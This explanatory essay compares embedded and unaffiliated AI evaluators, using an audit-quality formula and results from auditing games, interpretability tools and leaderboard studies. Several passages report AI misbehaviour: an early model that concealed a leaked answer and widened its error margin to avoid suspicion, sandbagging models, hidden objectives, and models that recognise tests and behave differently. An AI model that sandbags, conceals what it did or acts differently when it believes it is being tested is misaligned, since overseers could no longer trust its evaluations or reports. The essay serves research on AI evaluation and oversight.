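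In their letter, the researchers warned that dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and that current staff were afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR and included METR in its November pilots.

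METR declined to comment to NPR on the firings. It may have had good reasons, such as a duty of confidentiality or not knowing what its contacts had done. But critics would also expect silence from an evaluator that hoped to return to OpenAI, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is correct.

### Why evaluators need staff who will talk

An evaluator inside a large company has far more records than it can read, and it can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists. Staff can tell it which test gave a strange result, which alert their colleagues ignored or which team argued about a release. An outsider might have learned more from a frank conversation with one of the OpenAI employees who noticed the agents' forbidden activity in May than from thousands of transcripts.

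Formal requests to management may not reveal the same information. According to the House members' letter, which cites the *New York Times*, two employees warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that slowing down the testing would put release dates at risk. Constantin reports the lawmakers' complaint that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August. An evaluator that relied on management's answers could have missed the warnings too.

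Fear can cut off this source of information even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. Since they may lose their jobs for telling an evaluator too much and risk almost nothing by saying too little, the cautious choice is to answer only the question asked. The evaluator probably won't notice, because an employee hiding a worry looks much like one who has none. Contracts between developers and evaluators may do little to help if they protect only the evaluator.

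The evidence that this has happened is thin so far. It comes mainly from the three researchers, who have a grievance against OpenAI, and nobody has published a comparison of how freely its staff talked to outsiders before and after October. OpenAI could also argue that strict rules make deep access possible, since no company would let evaluators see its secrets if it couldn't trust its own staff with them. That argument would be stronger if the company explained to its staff in writing what they may tell an evaluator and which rules the three had broken.

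### Reputation and refused payment

Defenders of cooperative access reply that evaluators depend on their reputations. If former staff or a leaked draft revealed that METR had hidden a dangerous result, METR would lose its donors, many of its employees and its influence on governments. It would also lose its value to developers, because few people would trust praise from an evaluator that yields to pressure. Some evaluators, including METR, also refuse developers' money, so they don't lose a fee by publishing a harsh report.

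Refusing payment is a safeguard, but the developer still controls access, which an evaluator may find harder to replace than money. Donors can make up for a lost fee but can't provide access to an unreleased model. Individual evaluators may also hope to work for a developer one day, and an employer's policy on donations doesn't address that.

A developer can also damage its own reputation by dropping an evaluator. If OpenAI had dropped METR soon after the Hugging Face report, the company would have faced more questions from Congress and the press. This risk probably protects a well-known evaluator during a scandal, but a small evaluator whose invitation lapses in a quiet year can't count on anyone noticing.

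Concern for reputation works best at deterring evaluators from suppressing findings, because drafts and witnesses can expose them. It does less to deter them from choosing questions selectively, because a test that was never proposed leaves no such evidence. It may even help developers get undeserved credit, because the more the public trusts METR, the more a developer gains by announcing that METR has examined its model, regardless of how much METR was able to see.

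## Where the two positions part: finding a problem and reporting it

People who want deeper access worry mostly about problems that evaluators miss, while critics of cooperative access worry mostly about problems that evaluators find but the public never hears about. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a range of arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access to many auditors with more independence and less access. Comparing these arrangements requires some way of adding up missed problems and unreported ones.

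In 1981, Linda DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, calls this one of the two most cited definitions in the field. It applies to AI evaluations with little change.

### The formula

Let p be the chance, before any testing, that an AI model has a serious problem. Let d be the chance that the evaluator finds the problem if it exists, and r the chance that the public learns of it if the evaluator finds it. The public learns of an existing problem with chance d × r. If an evaluator finds half of all problems and the public learns of half of those, the public learns of a quarter of all problems.

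Usually, though, the public sees a clean report, meaning one that mentions no serious problem, and has to decide how far to trust it. Suppose for now that evaluators never report a problem that isn't there. Then every sound model gets a clean report, which happens with chance 1 − p. A model with a serious problem also gets one if the evaluator misses the problem or the finding never comes out, which happens with chance p(1 − dr). Added together, these make the total chance of a clean report, 1 − pdr. The chance that a problem remains after a clean report is the share of that total that comes from models with a problem:

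p(1 − dr) / (1 − pdr)

If d or r is zero, this equals p, so the report has told readers nothing. If both are 1, it equals zero.

Access mainly affects d, the chance that an evaluator finds a problem, and independence mainly affects r, the chance that it reports a problem it has found. Suppression lowers r, but a lack of independence can also lower d through selective questioning. An evaluator with a model's full weights could still have a low d on subjects that its host would prefer it to avoid. Undeserved credit changes neither number, and arises when readers overestimate d × r, the chance that a problem is both found and reported.

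### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 frontier models, 200 have a serious problem, so p = 0.2. All the numbers in this example are invented.

An unaffiliated researcher with black-box access finds 30% of the problems and publishes everything she finds, so the public learns of 60 problems. The other 140 are spread among 940 clean reports, so there is about a 15% chance that a problem remains after a clean report.

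An embedded evaluator finds 80% of the problems, or 160, but the public learns of only 60% of those, or 96. That leaves 104 problems among 904 clean reports, or about 11.5%. The embedded evaluator's clean reports are therefore more reassuring than the researcher's, even though the evaluator knows of 64 problems that the public doesn't. If the public learned of only 30% of the evaluator's findings, about 16% of the clean reports would hide a problem, and the researcher's would be more reassuring.

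| Who tests | d | r | Problems the public learns of, out of 200 | Clean reports, out of 1,000 | Chance that a problem remains after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated researcher | 0.3 | 1 | 60 | 940 | 14.9% |
| Embedded evaluator | 0.8 | 0.6 | 96 | 904 | 11.5% |
| Embedded evaluator that publishes less | 0.8 | 0.3 | 48 | 952 | 16.0% |
| Researcher and embedded evaluator (r = 0.6) together, if their misses are unrelated | | | about 127 | about 873 | 8.3% |

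The break-even point is r = 0.375, the researcher's 0.3 divided by the embedded evaluator's 0.8. It doesn't depend on p, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI models are can still agree about which evaluator to trust more. But it changes a lot with how much the extra access helps. If access raised d only from 0.3 to 0.4, the public would have to learn of more than three-quarters of the embedded evaluator's findings for its clean reports to deserve more trust than the researcher's.

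In this example, the public would learn of 16 more problems if the embedded evaluator's r rose by 0.1, but only 12 more if its d rose by the same amount. The researcher already publishes everything she finds, so she can disclose more only by raising d, and an increase of 0.1 would add 20 problems. Advocates of deeper access are therefore right that outsiders lack access, and their critics are also right that embedded evaluators lack independence.

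Setting the researcher's r at 1 is generous. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which could stop some of them from reporting problems too.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a similar formula for audits of AI agents. They multiply the chance of catching a fault by the chance of reporting it, and set the result to zero if the fault leaves no record the auditor can rely on. Leaving aside systems that review themselves, they put the chance of reporting at 60% for a company's own audit team, 90% for an outside firm the company pays, and 100% for an auditor that a third party appoints and pays. The chance of catching a fault ranges from about 10% to 86%, depending largely on how much the auditor's AI tools have in common with the audited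 system.

With those values, better detection helps far more than greater independence. But Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values rather than measuring them, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that choice, because they let the catch rate vary nearly ninefold and the reporting rate less than twofold. Someone who thought a dependent evaluator might publish only a tenth of its findings would reach a different conclusion with the same formula.

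Accountants have had similar trouble quantifying independence. Srivastava, Mock and Turner (2009), in *Bayesian and Belief-Functions Formulas for Auditor Independence Risk Assessment*, proposed ways to calculate the risk of a biased audit from the threats to an auditor's independence and the safeguards against them. They had no data on how each kind of threat leads to bias, so they assumed relationships that seemed logical.

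### What the formula leaves out

Evaluators sometimes report problems that aren't there. Suppose the researcher wrongly reports a problem in 5% of the 800 sound models. The chance that a model she reports as clean has a problem would rise only from 14.9% to 15.6%, but 40 of her 100 alarms would be false. An evaluator could reach d = 1 by raising an alarm about every model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a test's value depends on how differently safe and unsafe models respond to it. If 90% of both kinds fail, a model's result is no evidence of whether it is safe. Access probably reduces false alarms, because an embedded evaluator can ask the developer's staff whether a strange result comes from a bug in the test.

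The table's last row assumes that the two evaluators' misses are unrelated. They would be related if the developer let the embedded evaluator publish whatever outsiders would find anyway and blocked much of the rest. If the researcher's 60 problems were all among the embedded evaluator's 96, her work would add no published problems, and the chance of a remaining problem would go back up to 11.5%. Her presence might still be the reason the developer allowed those 60 to be published. If the two evaluators published entirely different problems, the chance would fall to about 5%.

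Shared misses matter even more when relying on many outsiders instead of a few embedded evaluators. If five researchers each found 30% of the problems and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 83%, more than the embedded evaluator would report even if it published everything. But suppose half of all serious problems show up only in hidden reasoning or company records, and each researcher finds 60% of the rest. Each would still find 30% of the total, but the five together would find only about 49%, and adding more researchers could not raise that above 50%.

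A model that recognises tests could cause every evaluator to miss the same problem. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sets out a naive calculation in which a misaligned AI misbehaves at random on 1% of tasks. If the odds of misalignment start out even, a long enough run of passed tests lowers them below 1 in 20,000. The calculation fails if the AI can tell tests from real use and chooses when to misbehave, because a misaligned AI can then pass any number of tests. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts a single strategy once it suspects a test, combining the results of all the tests can reveal no more about its safety than that strategy reveals.

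The formula also gives an evaluator no credit for problems that the developer fixes in private. In the example, the embedded evaluator found 64 problems that the public never heard about. If it told the developer about all of them and the developer fixed them before release, only the 40 that the evaluator missed would remain, or about 4% of its clean reports. Someone who cared only about the safety of the released models could reasonably prefer this evaluator to the researcher. But nobody outside could check the fixes, and other developers with the same problem wouldn't learn of it.

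Timing is also missing, so a finding counts the same whether it comes before release or six months later. For a model that a company uses only internally, as with the main model in the Hugging Face attack, an outsider's d is zero. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, and outsiders can't test a company's internal monitoring by sending prompts to its product. However, outsiders can keep testing a released model for as long as it is on sale, so their d may keep rising long after an embedded evaluator has finished its report.

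The formula also counts all serious problems equally. If the developer blocks mainly the worst findings, the public could learn of 60% of the embedded evaluator's findings but much less than 60% of the danger.

Perhaps the most serious omission is that readers don't know r. If they assumed that the embedded evaluator published everything, they would put the chance of a remaining problem at about 5%, when it was really 11.5% or even 16%. The evaluator that knew more might then mislead them more than the one that knew less. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) argues that investors rely on an auditor's name to judge whether accounts contain serious errors, and readers of an AI evaluation may do the same. We can't count on readers to treat silence as a bad sign, since *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that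 many people were too trusting about information that others had withheld.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research uses the term "evidence-laundering" for assessments whose conclusions rest on private facts the report doesn't state. He doesn't mean the term as a criticism, because the practice lets the public benefit from evidence a developer would never release. But readers can't check the reasoning, so they have to guess at both d and r.

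Shlegeris also describes a dilemma for anyone who rates developers without full access. If the rater makes a best guess about what a company hasn't disclosed, a company that is doing surprisingly badly gains by staying silent. If the rater assumes the worst, the company can tell its staff and the public that the rater has no idea what is going on. Readers of a clean report face a similar choice when they must assume a value for r.

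### The disputed points

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about which evaluators to rely on, because they disagree about the numbers to put into it:

- **How much depth raises d.** *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports broad academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny, but the break-even point depends on how much more.
- **How much outsiders find without permission.** Unaffiliated researchers may find many serious problems or only the obvious ones, and may find them too late to prevent harm.
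- **How far open models stand in for closed ones.** The problems of open-weight models may differ from those of the leading closed ones.
- **How far dependence lowers r.** *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they rely on a developer for future work, which leaves open how often they do so and by how much.
- **Whether contracts, law or technology can raise r without lowering d.** A developer that loses control over what an evaluator publishes may respond by showing the evaluator less.

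## How much more evaluators find when they see more

Nobody can measure directly how many problems evaluators miss in a frontier model, because nobody has a complete list of its problems. Researchers instead run auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask people or AI agents who don't know what it is to find it. Repeating the same game with different tools gives a rough idea of how much each kind of access raises d, the chance that an evaluator finds a problem that exists. Sharing documents, fine-tuning, raw reasoning and activations burdens developers to different degrees, so it helps to know how much evaluators gain from each.

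### Documents and the hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in which auditors looked for a secret aim planted in a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model was trained. The researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional academic paper. The paper supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as lower scores for sending people to the doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal it. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model was exploiting known errors in its grader,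 not just list its odd habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams won the auditing game. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same challenge to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. Its tools included a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents succeeded when the autoencoder had been trained on data that included the invented documents and failed when it had not. The autoencoder may therefore have worked largely as a complicated way of searching the training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that success in the earlier work depended on access to that data.

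Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, then tested documents and activations separately. They built a tool that translates activations into English. One copy of the model writes a short description of an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards the pair for accuracy. AI auditors using only this tool and ordinary conversation could find the hidden aim without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. A sparse autoencoder trained only on generic text did not reliably help.

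Searching documents alone also worked very well. Auditors who could search only data from the first stage of training often searched for something like "reward model" and found the invented paper almost at once. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse, because they seemed to assume that misbehaviour starts in the later stages and mostly looked there.

The translator's success needs some qualification. It began as a copy of the model under test, so nobody could have built it without the weights. A translator for a later layer didn't bring up reward models at all. The researchers also changed the earlier marking scheme to give credit for evidence from activations, because they thought it had been too strict, and checked the new scheme against their own marks on 22 reports. The translator helped auditors connect a habit to its cause, but it didn't help them find significantly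 more habits.

Access to both activations and training documents helped Anthropic's staff find out why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The translator's output suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was really a foreign speaker, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led staff to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. A customer could have reported the strange answers but not traced them to their source.

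Developers have reason to withhold training data, since it can reveal how they build their models. But the auditors in this game only needed to search the data. A developer could run the search tool on its own machines and show evaluators just the passages that match their queries.

### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

Fine-tuning has the clearest quantitative evidence in its favour. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well an evaluator can bring back knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and saved eight versions for each method. One more version from another group brought the total to 65 models. They tested each model with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed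 the model's activations or weights.

The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After the most successful method of removing this knowledge, it answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would give. The best prompt-based attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester with only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack that changed the model raised the score to 66%. Only one removal method held up well against fine-tuning, and it impaired the model's ability to write fluently.

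The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then tried private attacks that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60. An evaluator can therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of the worst that someone could get out of a model with prompts. The estimate isn't a guaranteed ceiling, since the private attacks beat fine-tuning on five models. It can also be far too high for a closed model, whose customers might never get past 28%. When Che and colleagues tried to predict the worst result that prompts could produce, adding the results of model-changing attacks raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest gain. The 65 models are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all descend from one small model and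 most are successive versions of one another.

A model that underperforms on purpose is harder to evaluate, because the evaluator doesn't know whether there is any hidden ability to recover. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, built five models for an auditing game. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, and three were honest, though two of the honest ones had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A separate team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers.

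In the first phase, the team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It judged only one model correctly, a sandbagger. It suspected all three honest models and declared the other sandbagger the only model fit to deploy. The rules may have made these errors look worse, because the team had to be at least 90% confident about a sandbagger to win and probably exaggerated its confidence.

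In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained models on a single correct answer to a test and checked whether their scores jumped. This exposed the sandbagger it had trusted and cleared one honest model. But the team also stopped suspecting the sandbagger it had caught earlier, so it ended with two correct judgments out of five. In the formula, d stayed at one in two, while false alarms fell from three honest models to two.

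Lack of time seems to explain this poor result at least as well as the limits of deeper access. The second sandbagger underperformed only on hacking exercises, and the team never got round to fine-tuning it on those. When the researchers did so after the game, fine-tuning on one demonstration raised its score by about 35 percentage points, which they think would have convinced the team. More time would not have prevented every false alarm. The same training raised an honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and an evaluator can't easily tell whether a model has stopped holding back or has just learned something.

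Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After fine-tuning on one demonstration, both sandbaggers performed at least as well as they did when the researchers unlocked their full abilities. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that their sandbaggers' abilities may have been unusually easy to restore, because people had trained the models to underperform. The study also included only ten models, counting those in an easier trial game, and one team of auditors.

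White-box access doesn't raise d much if evaluators can't tell when their tools are working. In the first phase, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell honest statements from deceptive ones. The probe gave consistently high scores for deception to the most important model in that phase, a sandbagger that the team went on to trust. The team didn't believe the scores because the probe also reacted to double negatives, including those of an honest model, and they couldn't work out how to correct for this.

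An evaluator who needs only one demonstration won't use much computing power. The main drawback of offering fine-tuning is probably the security risk, because the process may produce a version of the model with weaker safeguards.

### Raw reasoning

Raw reasoning is most useful for working out why a model did something. Anthropic describes a case from an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It submitted the leaked number without mentioning this, and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Someone who saw only the final answer would have had little reason to doubt it. Activations supported this explanation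 of the model's behavior and also suggested that the search was an accident.

Evaluators can learn more if they can edit a model's reasoning as well as read it. When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed o3's speculation about being tested from its reasoning, its covert actions nearly doubled. By only reading the reasoning, the researchers could have found that o3 behaved better when it mentioned a test, but not that thinking about a test caused the better behavior. The scenarios that prompted the thought might also have given o3 less reason to misbehave.

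A customer could run this experiment through a public API (the connection through which outside software uses a model) only if they could get the model's raw reasoning, edit it and have the model continue from the edited version. OpenAI gives customers at most a summary of o3's reasoning. But the experiment doesn't require outsiders to handle the weights or activations, so a developer could support it with a special connection for evaluators.

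Evaluators cannot rely on a model's reasoning to show whether it has recognised a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in situations that looked like tests. They then steered the models' reasoning so that it contained no detectable mention of testing. The models still behaved differently in test-like and ordinary situations, with a difference of 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one.

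Raw reasoning is easy for a developer to provide, because the model writes it anyway. The developer's main worry is probably that competitors could train their own models on it, but that risk is much smaller with a few evaluators under contract than with millions of customers.

### Activations and unspoken awareness

The 6.5% rate of unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview comes from automated audits, in which an AI agent puts the model through invented scenarios. Anthropic first removed scenarios in which the model was told about testing or monitoring. It then applied an activation translator at the start of each model turn and had a grader check whether the translation mentioned a test. The model showed no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clear awareness in 7.6%, most of it unspoken.

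Those percentages count single turns, which understates the problem. When Anthropic counted whole conversations instead, nearly 29% contained some unspoken awareness of being tested. As a check, it looked at about 2,700 turns from its own staff's coding sessions and found signs of awareness in only seven. The translator evidently doesn't report awareness indiscriminately, although routine coding looks much less like a test than the dramatic scenarios in an audit.

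Evaluators can't make this measurement through a public API, because the API returns text and not activations, and building the translator requires the model's weights. A customer could ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question might prompt the model to piece together clues it hadn't noticed earlier, and that a deceptive model might lie.

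Anthropic found similar gaps in Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 random points in each of the model's responses and detected awareness of being tested in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. But on an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the translator detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the random points missed the relevant passage. Anthropic still found significant rates of awareness in its later Mythos 5 model, which didn't always put that awareness into words.

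White-box access has revealed a lot of hidden awareness of being tested, but it is less clear how much misbehaviour this awareness conceals. The amount found so far is modest. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in Mythos Preview's alignment scores on the scenarios that produced the most unspoken awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal sense of being tested in an early version, the model became more willing to help people misuse it, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without suppression.

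The measurements are also uncertain, because nobody can check what a model believed and the translator's descriptions often contain made-up details. The descriptions are more reliable about general themes than about specific facts, and when the same claim appears at several neighbouring points. Anthropic's separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the translator.

Activations can also keep an evaluator from overestimating how deceptive a model is. In one test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had disagreed, which looks like a small deception. The translator and a second method both suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. The signs of deception appeared only as it wrote the number, so the researchers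 concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

Sharing activations is harder for a developer than sharing text. It requires special equipment, and evaluators who want to train their own translator need nearly full access to the weights. The developer could more easily let evaluators use its own translator and see only the descriptions, but then they would have to trust a tool that the developer built.

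### When better prompting did as well

Methods that use activations have done worse than good prompting when the two were compared directly. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, ran the largest comparison so far. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It could always chat with the model normally, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. The researchers ran each combination of model and tools 16 times.

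| Investigator's extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None: ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many fragments of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Results of a standard set of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
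| Changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confessing, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. On the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

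Some tools failed because the investigator used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text but had no helper to write the fragments, it never tried to do so. Trying to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these. In other cases, it didn't understand good evidence it had. Activations from a model that cheated on programming tests pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable investigator might do better with the same access.

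In a smaller study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret and had a weaker model guess it. Writing the first words of the model's answer for it revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. White-box tools usually beat simple questioning but did less well than this method. In an earlier draft, white-box tools looked unrealistically effective in one setting because training had left an obvious mark on the models' activations. Much of that advantage disappeared once the researchers mixed in unrelated training data. This shows how easily a planted flaw can favour one method.

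Neither study shows that a customer can match an evaluator with deeper access. The best tools counted as black-box because they used text, but they required control over parts of the conversation that a chat service usually writes itself. Cywiński and colleagues describe having a model continue a half-written user message as non-standard access. A developer could easily grant this control without revealing anything about the model's internals. The auditor in both studies also knew there was something to find, and both studies came out before Anthropic published its activation translator. Their results come from flaws planted in open models and may not carry over to flaws that arise on their own in closed ones.

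Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate of how much independence is worth giving up for each kind of access. Suppose an outsider who can only converse with a model publishes everything she finds. On the models where activations helped, an evaluator who used them would have to publish about 86% of its findings for its clean reports to deserve as much trust as hers. On the models with the stronger training against confessing, she would find more than the evaluator using activations, so its clean reports would deserve less trust than hers even if it published everything. An evaluator with the best text-based tool would need to publish only about 61%. For knowledge that a developer has tried to remove, an evaluator who can fine-tune may need to publish a much smaller share still, because prompts sometimes recover almost nothing.

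## What unaffiliated researchers have caught after release

Tests of released products show what outsiders find in practice, which auditing games don't, but they can't be used to estimate d. Some of the best-known outside testers have ties to a developer, including some who used only the access any customer could buy.

### Scores that customers could not reproduce

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems on which no other model had passed 2%. The research institute Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested o3 after its public launch in 2025. o3 scored about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

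The likely explanation is computing power. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning much more computing on each problem. OpenAI had also published a lower score that matched Epoch's. Epoch therefore showed that the headline figure described a system customers couldn't buy, not that OpenAI had made a false statement. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse) reports later results in which o3 came third, behind two other OpenAI models.

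Epoch didn't need permission to test o3, but it had a contract with OpenAI, so by a strict definition it was not an unaffiliated researcher. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was holding back. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that OpenAI was involved, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement.

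OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The 50 held-back solutions provide a partial check, since a model that had memorised the other answers should do worse on those problems. But a model with a true score of 10% would solve about five of the 50, and could easily solve anywhere from one to nine by chance, so the check would reveal only a large unfair advantage.

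The contract left Epoch free to publish results for any model, so it could publish a score well below the one its funder had claimed. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors and the public about funding and data access from the start.

Ordinary users caught a similar gap in Meta's Llama 4. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site's operator ranks the models by these votes. An experimental version of Llama 4 came second. When Meta released the official version, users quickly noticed that it lacked the ranked version's expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled the ranked version as experimental, but many people had assumed it was the same as the official one. The operator, then called LMArena, published more than 2,000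 of the comparisons and tightened its rules.

### Private entries in a public ranking

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how companies prepare for the same ranking. They analysed 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers. Much of this data was public, and they collected some from the website themselves.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, so they weren't neutral. They began investigating the leaderboard after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. They learned in conversations with the organisers that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model, and then submitted private versions of their own to measure the benefit. They disclosed all of this. They had no special access to other companies' models, but an ordinary visitor to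 the site couldn't have done the same study.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there in a single month before it released Llama 4. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. The organisers had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

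Private testing can inflate a score even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions of a model, and chance variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the company publishes only that score, readers will attribute the extra points to the model's quality when they are due to luck. If some versions really are better than others, part of the gain from picking the highest score is real.

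LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of this effect but not the count of 27. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It pointed out that a much larger figure of over 100 points came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena also said that any company could test privately, that it had published this policy in March 2024 and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

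A company that sees more of the site's data can use it to train models that do well there. The point about new votes is a good answer to the worry about lucky scores, but it doesn't address this advantage. Singh and colleagues found that adding such data to training could raise a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so the result may not carry over to human votes on the site.

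The study led to changes. Under the April 2026 policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. A company that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the company doesn't do so. Companies may still test several versions privately and be the only ones to see the results, although Singh and colleagues had wanted every score published.

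### Voting questions

Several groups tested chatbots on questions about the US midterm elections of November 2026. The day before the vote, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Part of the evidence came from a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The testers put voters' questions to commercial products and did not need the developers' consent.

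In October, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong roughly a third of the time, Microsoft's Copilot a quarter and ChatGPT a tenth. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

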